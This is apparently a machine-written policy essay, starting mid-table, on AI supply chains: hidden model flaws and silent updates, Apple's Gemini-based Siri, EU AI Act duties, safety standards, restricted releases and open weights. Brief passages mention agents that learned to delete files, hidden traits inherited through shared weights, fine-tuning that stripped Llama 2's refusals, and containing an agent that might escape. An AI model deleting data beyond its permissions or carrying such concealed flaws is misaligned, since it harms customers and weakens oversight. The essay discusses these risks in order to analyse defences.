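| An intruder copies the customer's code from the supplier's servers | Help only by limiting what the agent sends there | Doesn't help |

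A firm can limit the harm from a model's hidden flaw by restricting the agent's permissions, if the flaw makes the agent attempt a forbidden action. The student agents that learned to delete files, for example, would have done little harm without permission to delete. A tendency to write insecure code is harder to contain, because the code runs later, inside the customer's product, where the agent's permissions no longer apply. A second model can help check the code, preferably one from another supplier, since two copies of the same model may overlook the same weakness.

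If the supplier updates a model without notice, the firm can't stage the rollout, because it doesn't know there is a new version to test. The best protection is to buy a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter, if it offers one, and to run the same test tasks every day. With 200 tasks, a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% means about 20 more failures, far more than chance would normally produce. But if the tests check only whether the code the model writes runs, they won't show that an update has made that code less secure.

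Running an open-weight model on its own servers would spare the firm silent updates, but not hidden flaws.

### Who runs Siri?

Apple has much more control over the technology it buys than most downstream firms do. On 12 January 2026, Google and Apple jointly announced a multi-year collaboration in which the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). These models power Apple's assistant, Siri. Apple also trains its own models, so it is both a follower and a downstream firm.

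At first the companies seemed to disagree about who would host the models. Mint's *Next-gen Siri to run on Google servers?* contrasts their statements to investors. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said that the models would run on Apple's devices and in Private Cloud Compute, its system for handling requests that are too demanding for a phone. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called Google Apple's "preferred cloud provider". Both turned out to be right, because in June Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple lists five models:

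| Model | Main use | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | General tasks on the device | Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Expressive voices and dictation | Apple's more powerful devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | General server requests | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Creating and editing images | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Using tools and complex reasoning | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud |

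Google therefore hosts only the most capable model, and even there Apple keeps "complete control" of the Private Cloud Compute software, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. This control depends on attestation, in which the server's hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running. An Apple device trusts the server only if Apple has approved that software. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines involved and requires confirmation from at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak users' data. It promises to publish the software for outside researchers to inspect.

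This should prevent the silent updates that worry the coding firm, as long as Apple's approval covers the model as well as the software around it. It would not catch a hidden flaw that was already there when Apple gave its approval, because attestation can show only that a server is running what Apple approved. Apple also said the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview, so early users had to rely more on trust.

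### Who decides how Siri behaves, and who answers for it?

Apple sets most of Siri's behaviour. Apple says it uses its own classification of sensitive content, gives the models further safety training in many languages, and adds language-specific filters. Native speakers help test the models for weaknesses. Apple also writes Siri's standing instructions. Notebookcheck reports that the analyst Max Weinbach found some of them in a test version of iOS 27, and that they begin with the statement that Siri is nothing more than software.

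Google's influence on Apple's models is harder to determine. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, as saying that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. His colleague Amar Subramanya said that Apple had refined four of its five models on Gemini's outputs, a technique called distillation. He said only that the fifth, Cloud Pro, was similar in quality to Google's best models.

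Apple also says that all its models share "a common initial foundation", but does not say which company trained it. Hidden traits pass much more easily between models that start from the same weights, so if Google trained the foundation, Apple's models may have inherited flaws that neither company knows about.

When Siri fails, users deal with Apple. Apple's usage terms for Siri don't refer to Google, and they let Apple change or withdraw features without notice or liability. These terms supplement Apple's general software licence and don't themselves specify who pays if Siri gives a harmful answer. Apple is more explicit about a different product, its customer-support chatbot. Under Apple's *Support Assistant Terms of Use*, people use the chatbot at their "sole risk", and Apple accepts no liability to them for incorrect or harmful outputs.

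A court might not uphold such terms, especially where consumer law limits them. If Google's technology caused a fault, Apple's ability to recover its losses from Google would depend on the contract between them, which they have not published. The public would still see the failure as Siri's, and Apple's reputation would suffer most.

### How EU law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to the firms along this chain. In the coding example, the supplier is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the firm that sells the agent is the provider of an AI system. The customer whose programmers use the agent is the deployer.

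Under EU law, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation) and it can generate language, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

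The documents for downstream firms cover the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications and where the training data came from. The provider must keep them up to date, which may help a buyer notice a major change. But the Commission's list does not include a right to inspect the model or to receive advance notice of updates. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk may not have to supply these documents, although their customers can examine the models.

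A firm that merely integrates a model takes on the duties for the AI system, while the supplier keeps those for the model. But according to PPC Land, if the supplier has explicitly excluded the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product for the EU has to meet the model duties too.

### The one-third rule

A firm that modifies a model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a modification would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to make the firm a provider. Fine-tuning that used 10²¹ FLOP would be at 1/20,000 of that threshold.

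If the technology firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. In this example the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a sixth of the true one, so the technology firm could become a provider sooner if its supplier kept the figure secret.

A firm that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If it modified a systemic-risk model, however, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the firm must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

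Few firms will cross the threshold, and the rule spares small firms a good deal of paperwork. But computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. For example, the fine-tuning that removed Llama 2's refusals used little computation. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, reports that the Commission will decide case by case what counts as a "significant change" to a model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

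Apple's position is different because it sells the models under its own name. The Act treats a firm as a model's provider if it develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Apple would therefore probably be the provider of its models in the EU, however much of the work Google did. If a firm offered Gemini under Google's name, Google would still have the provider's duties.

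Most of a deployer's duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Deployers of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. These rules do not yet apply, and they would not normally cover a coding agent. The customer in the example therefore has few duties under the Act, although it decides how carefully to review the agent's work.

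### Should downstream firms have more duties?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that rules for suppliers alone can fail, because firms that build on a model can make it more dangerous. They may weaken its safeguards or make it more capable, possibly without meaning to. An improvement that helps an agent find bugs for a customer could also help a criminal find them.

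They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model through fine-tuning, scaffolding or other techniques. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The coding firm is therefore a downstream developer even if it never changes the model's weights. Under the Commission's one-third rule, by contrast, scaffolding does not count unless it involves further training, however much it improves the model's capabilities.

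Williams and colleagues compare three policies for the EU and the UK, assuming that both will regulate suppliers:

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Reaches the firm that adds the risk | They are numerous and varied, and may know too little about the model to make it safe |
| Make suppliers reduce the risks of modification | Concentrates on a few firms with money and expertise | Suppliers can't foresee every change, and may forbid useful ones |
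| Clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance | Keeps regulation narrow | May not reduce the risk enough |

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both model suppliers and the downstream developers that build on their models, and some duties for suppliers. They also recommend that governments monitor downstream developers and be ready to regulate those that could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Those developers might have to test a modified model for new dangerous abilities or report incidents.

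This order makes sense for models that suppliers keep on their own servers, where they can limit fine-tuning and watch for misuse. It works less well for open-weight models, because the supplier loses control when it publishes the weights. Duties on the firm that modifies the model would then be more useful, though they would not stop someone willing to break the law.

### How much can a buyer demand?

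A contract can cover some of what the law leaves out. The coding firm could ask for a fixed version of the model, notice before any change, prompt reports of security incidents, and compensation if the supplier's mistake harms a customer. It could also ask for the right to send in an auditor, who could check which version the supplier was running and how long it kept customers' code. But a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, so its main power is the threat to buy elsewhere, which is credible only if it has a second supplier ready.

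Apple had several reasons to expect better terms. It tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google, according to TechBriefly (2026), which also cites an unnamed source as saying that the agreement is not exclusive. Apple also said it would continue to develop its own AI (Shivam, 2026). It is a valuable customer, too. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple will pay $1 billion a year, though neither company has confirmed the figure.

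Even Apple depends on its suppliers for computing capacity. Apple warned in its *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, that it relies partly on other firms' cloud services and might not get enough computing power on reasonable terms, or at all. A shortage could limit its products or delay new features. Apple still runs Private Cloud Compute on its own servers, which gives it a fallback, but its most capable model was optimised for the Nvidia chips it uses at Google.

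### Buyers who changed a supplier's practice

Apple's demands changed how its suppliers worked. MacRumors reports that Apple wanted Nvidia's latest chips but required a configuration that prevented the chips from reading its servers' contents. Apple says it and Google then built protections that go well beyond the usual ones for confidential computing, which hides data from the company that owns the machines. Other customers may also benefit. According to InfoQ (2026), Google announced a cheaper confidential computing service alongside the Apple work, although it may have planned the service anyway.

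Many smaller customers together can also influence a provider's policies. In March 2023, after six months of collecting feedback from its API customers, OpenAI stopped training on the data they sent unless they opted in. It also ended an inconvenient safety check, the review of customers' products before launch, and said better automated monitoring had made this possible.

In both cases buyers wanted protection for themselves. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, because each would bear only a tiny part of the damage. Suppose a precaution would cost a supplier $100 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would save the world an average of $1 billion a year, ten times its cost. But a customer that would bear $10 million of the damage would save an average of only $10,000 a year. Even if 1,000 such customers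 each paid that much, they would cover only a tenth of the cost.

The same customer might lose $5 million if the coding agent deleted its database. It would pay up to $50,000 a year for a precaution that reduced the chance of that loss by one percentage point, five times what it would pay to make the wider disaster less likely. Some precautions reduce both risks, so buyers have a reason to pay for them. Better containment, for example, keeps an agent out of a customer's live systems and also makes it harder for a more dangerous agent to escape.

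A government has more reason than other buyers to pay to prevent a catastrophe, because it is also responsible for the whole country's losses. If a fifth of the damage would fall on its own people, the precaution is worth $200 million a year to it, twice what the precaution costs. The government could reasonably pay the full cost, or refuse to buy from suppliers that don't take the precaution.

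## Does a firm that falls behind lose its say over standards and releases?

Besides buying from the leaders, a firm without a leading model can influence them by helping to write the industry's safety standards or by releasing a model of its own. Large American followers have kept their place in discussions of standards, while most small and foreign developers have none. Followers of any size can have a lot of influence over releases, because a single open release can end a restriction that all the leaders observe.

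### Which companies help to set standards?

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published one by December 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on the safety of advanced models, is more selective. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed six members in 2025. The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Followers take part in all three:

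| Company | Position | Signed the accord | Forum member | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Follower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Follower | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Follower and chip supplier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Followers and downstream firms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, Z.ai | Followers | No | No | No, though both promised to at Seoul |
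| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Followers | No | No | No |

Half of the accord's signatories, half of the Forum's members and nine of the 12 companies with frameworks trail the frontier. But how far a company trails doesn't explain whether it is included in these groups. In June 2026 Alibaba's best model was only one point behind Google's on Epoch AI's index, yet Alibaba is in none of them. Amazon belongs to the Forum, although its Ergo model was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release.

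The Forum's rules help to explain Amazon's membership. A member must show a commitment to safety and have the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft sell the leaders' models through their clouds. A company a few months behind can also qualify with its own model, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

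Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. Meta, as a member, could therefore hear about a new jailbreak directly from a leading firm, while Mistral, which isn't a member, might have to wait until someone published it.

### What did followers promise?

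METR, which trains no models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic, a leading developer, adopted it first and gave other companies an example to copy. Most of the companies that followed were behind the frontier.

The copies vary. METR compares the 12 frameworks on nine elements, such as danger thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for stopping development. The number of elements in each is:

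| Companies | Elements out of nine |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| xAI | 6 |
| Naver, Nvidia | 5 |
| Cohere | 4 |

The frameworks of all three leaders cover every subject counted, but so do those of three companies that trail, including G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The count records only whether a framework covers a subject, not how strict the framework is. It also predates Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause.

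Eight firms that signed the Seoul commitments have not published the safety framework they promised. None of them is a leader in AI, and they face no penalty for breaking the promise. One of them, Mistral, came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking.

### How a follower drafted the White House accord

Under the accord, companies that develop or deploy frontier models promise four layers of oversight. As Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains, these are:

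- internal controls that monitor a model's dangerous capabilities and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to his conversation with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives. They sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives before they had lunch with Trump. Huang helped win their support. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but Semafor and Politico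 reported much the same thing.

Meta was behind the frontier at the time, so it probably got this role through its access to politicians rather than its models. The leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, had less success with their own proposals. Both had supported slower development earlier that month, but the accord sets no limit on speed.

The accord, which creates no regulator and has no penalties, suits Zuckerberg's views. He had opposed an independent AI regulator in an August call with Trump, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese report relaying Politico's account. He also thinks each company should set its own pace. However, Trump had dismissed worries about AI as a hoax two weeks before the lunch, so he might have refused anything stricter, whoever drafted it. A voluntary speed limit would also have been hard to keep. In the model from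 *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, once firms have slowed to the best common pace, each would gain by speeding up again.

The accord may still matter a good deal to companies that did not sign it. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that signatories will meet regularly to set standards and that the text allows its measures to become law later. Meta, xAI and Nvidia could therefore help write rules that eventually bind a start-up. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor.

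Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. They avoid its deadlines but may have less say in its standards. They and others can still try to influence a new federal task force, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February. It will consult AI companies, consumers and public interest groups, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

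### Which companies had no say?

Smaller developers have had less access to the government. In August 2026 the White House agreed with large AI companies on a voluntary system in which officials review frontier models before release. Meta and Nvidia attended the meeting along with the three leaders. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing and that the government does not plan to publish the rules.

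A company left out of the discussions may therefore not know which models the system covers, or which "trusted partners" get early access to them. Smaller developers worry that the system will entrench closed models with the government's approval. Well-connected firms that are behind are better placed. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May, Microsoft and xAI joined Google in agreeing to let CAISI test early versions of their models.

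### What antitrust law lets competitors agree

Competitors that write standards together risk breaking antitrust law. American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of a lawsuit can deter companies even from agreements that would pass this test.

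Under antitrust law, sharing accident reports or testing one another's models is relatively easy to defend. Even so, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, perhaps because they feared scrutiny from regulators. A joint pause is much harder to defend because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the main things antitrust law forbids.

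The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection by applying the rule of reason to qualifying projects and limiting damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. The government's guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but the antitrust agencies withdrew them in December 2024.

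Felstead suggests that Congress extend the research law to pauses with a clear safety trigger and a time limit. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts sharing information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law. Without new legislation, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

Antitrust law discourages leaders from pausing together, which works against followers commercially because a joint pause would give them time to catch up. But it also protects followers from standards that exist mainly to keep them out. In one American case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a standards body to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the largest of them was not immune from an antitrust claim. Leaders that designed a safety test mainly to exclude smaller rivals could face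 a similar claim.

### Influence without a leading model

A firm can also change the industry's practices by controlling something that developers need. Cloud companies decide which models they offer and on what terms. Amazon and Microsoft could require a safety test before listing a model, although a leader that sells through several clouds could avoid the cloud with the strictest test.

Apple has similar power over apps through its operating systems and app store. Since November 2025, its App Store rules have required developers to get users' explicit permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI, even if that company is a leader in AI. Such rules affect how a model reaches the public, but not how its developer trains it or uses it internally.

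Open technical standards are another route, and Hugging Face used one to make downloaded models safer. Many developers stored model weights in pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file, so an attacker could disguise malware as a model. Hugging Face created safetensors, an alternative format that stores only data.

In 2023 Hugging Face and two AI developers, EleutherAI and Stability AI, commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the new safetensors format. The auditors found no critical flaw, and Hugging Face made the format the default in its software. It has since become the usual format for open-weight models, and OpenAI used it for those it published in 2025.

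Hugging Face was able to spread its new safetensors format without a frontier model because it ran the site where people downloaded models and wrote much of the software they used to open them. The format also loaded faster, so developers had little reason to resist it. A standard that made models slower or more expensive would be harder to spread this way. Safetensors also protects only the person who downloads the file, so it doesn't stop anyone from using a model to cause harm.

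Leading firms, too, can shape standards by publishing their own. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it.

### How long does a restricted release last?

Followers influence releases in a different way, by making a leader's restrictions less useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in September OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers. Such restrictions give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before criminals get the same tools, but they lose most of their value once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

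The UK's AI Security Institute has put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, and followers publish each model as soon as it is ready, the restrictions would last until:

| Restricted model | First limited release | Open model matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |

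GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox by October 2026. That fits the first estimate but does not prove that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on all cyber tasks.

Restricted models may take longer to match than these dates suggest, because a follower that can't buy access to a model can't easily distil it. But the restriction lasts only until the first follower openly releases a comparable model. If each follower's lag is equally likely to be anywhere from four to seven months, the restriction lasts 5.5 months on average with one follower and 4.6 months with four working independently.

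Whether four to seven months is long enough depends on how quickly people install security fixes. Suppose that a fix is ready as soon as defenders get the restricted model, and that a constant share of the remaining unprotected machines install it each month:

| Share that install the fix each month | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half | 6% | 1% |
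| A quarter | 32% | 13% |
| A tenth | 66% | 48% |

The restriction would protect most users of a web browser that updates itself. It would do much less for hospital equipment or factory machinery, which owners often update slowly. Defenders also need time to find the weaknesses and write the fixes, so more machines would remain exposed.

Once a follower releases an open model that can do the same things, a leader that keeps its restriction loses customers and protects few people. The follower has then in effect decided when the restriction ends, even if it had no part in imposing it. The follower also can't undo its release, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a leader can tighten the filters on its servers after a mistake.

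Governments have limited means to prevent this. In July 2026 Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). A ban could stop American companies from using these models, but it would not stop criminals who already had copies.

### Why followers publish their weights

A follower loses little revenue by publishing a model, because customers won't pay much for capabilities that are several months old. The free model can also attract users and developers who would otherwise choose a leader. A leader that published its best model would give away its main product.

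Some companies make money by selling what people need to run open models. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more organisations run their own models. In March 2026 it formed a coalition with Mistral, Cursor and six other companies to build open models. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would develop the first base model with Mistral, and that other members would contribute data, tests and expertise. Each member can then adapt the model for its own customers without paying for all the initial training.

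Customers also want models that no supplier can take away. A government or company that runs an open model on its own servers does not need an American developer's permission. When G42 joined an alliance that develops open security tools, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

These motives weaken as a company catches up. Meta and Alibaba still publish some weights but sell several of their strongest models only through an API. A follower that catches up may stop undermining the leaders' restrictions because it then has a valuable model of its own to protect.

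### Can open models make the world safer?

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them. In July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open weights. None of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, as James points out, so they had little to lose commercially from open releases. Days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which builds and shares open security tools. Its 37 founding members included Microsoft and SpaceX but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Raj in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*.

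Nvidia's main example is the attack on Hugging Face that month. Nvidia says closed AI tools could not tell defenders from attackers and blocked essential parts of the investigation. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the attack.

This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence that everyone should have an unrestricted model. Leaders could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.2. But the attack lasted only three days, so a company that had not already applied might have been approved too late. Approval also wouldn't help organisations that can't send evidence of a break-in to another company's servers, unless the developer let them run the model themselves.

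Nvidia also argues that open tools avoid a single point of failure. If every defender relied on one closed model, an outage or a flaw in it would affect them all. But using several closed suppliers would also reduce that risk, so open weights are not the only way to do so.

Open models therefore help both attackers and defenders. GLM-5.2 helped to contain an attack in July, and its successor could build attacks on Firefox by October. Publishing a model is hardest to justify while the leading firms are still restricting a capability and defenders are using the time to fix their software. It becomes easier to justify once closed models with the same abilities are widely available, because criminals then gain less from it.

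### Do the rules apply only to leaders?

Most rules for frontier developers do not depend directly on how far behind a company is. They use other tests, and some followers fall outside each of them:

| Rule | Main test | Followers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Small companies, however capable their models |
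| EU duties for systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Companies that use less computation |
| US review before release | Closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk | Companies that publish their weights or trail too far |
| White House accord | A signature | Everyone who did not sign |

The revenue test separates large companies from small ones rather than leaders from followers. It covers many followers, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba, which all earn far more than $500 million a year. It exempts small companies such as Z.ai, which reported revenue of about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million) for 2024.

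California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies from some of its requirements. As METR notes, a "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer above the law's computing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but below its revenue threshold doesn't have to do this, but must still report serious incidents and publish some information about its new models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

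The EU does not exempt developers of systemic-risk models for having low revenue, although smaller companies can comply in simpler ways. EU law therefore covers a small company that trains a very large model, while the American state laws would exempt that company from their main duties.

A computing threshold favours followers of any size, because matching an old capability takes less computation every year. Suppose a leader trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts it above California's threshold. If progress continues at the central rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a follower can match that model six months later with 40% less computation, or 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The same can happen at the EU's lower threshold, though the European Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

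Companies can submit a model for federal review for up to 30 days before release, but the system appears to leave out open-weight models, according to Nolan. For a leader that is four months ahead, a 30-day delay would use up a quarter of its lead. Its staff might also have limited access to the model during the review, which would restrict their use of it in research. A follower that published its weights would avoid both the delay and the access limits. The open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that most worry officials in Washington would also go unreviewed.

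### Who benefits from the exemptions?

Exemptions make trailing somewhat safer for a small firm. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to maintain a safety framework and report on it. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 10% for one with $20 million. An exempt firm also avoids the rules' penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation in California.

People harmed by a company's model could still sue the company even if it is exempt from safety rules, and they might point to the precautions that larger rivals took. Nolan also reports the argument that exempting open models from the federal review could hurt their makers, because buyers may prefer closed models that the government has approved.

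The exemptions do little harm to everyone else when small companies have weak models, and they leave more room for new competitors. They become dangerous when a small company is only a few months behind. Revenue is a poor measure of how capable a company's models are, although it is a reasonable guide to what the company can afford. Z.ai, for example, was well below the revenue threshold in 2024, and two years later its GLM-5.3 could build attacks on a major web browser.

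A rule based on capability would fit the danger better. A government institute could test any model near the frontier, and the developer would have to add safeguards if the model had a capability for which the leading firms had needed them. The government could pay for the tests, which would spare small firms much of the cost. The institute would have to test open-weight models before publication, because safeguards added later would not reach copies already downloaded. The rule would still have little force against a foreign developer that published its weights online and sold nothing in the country that made the rule.
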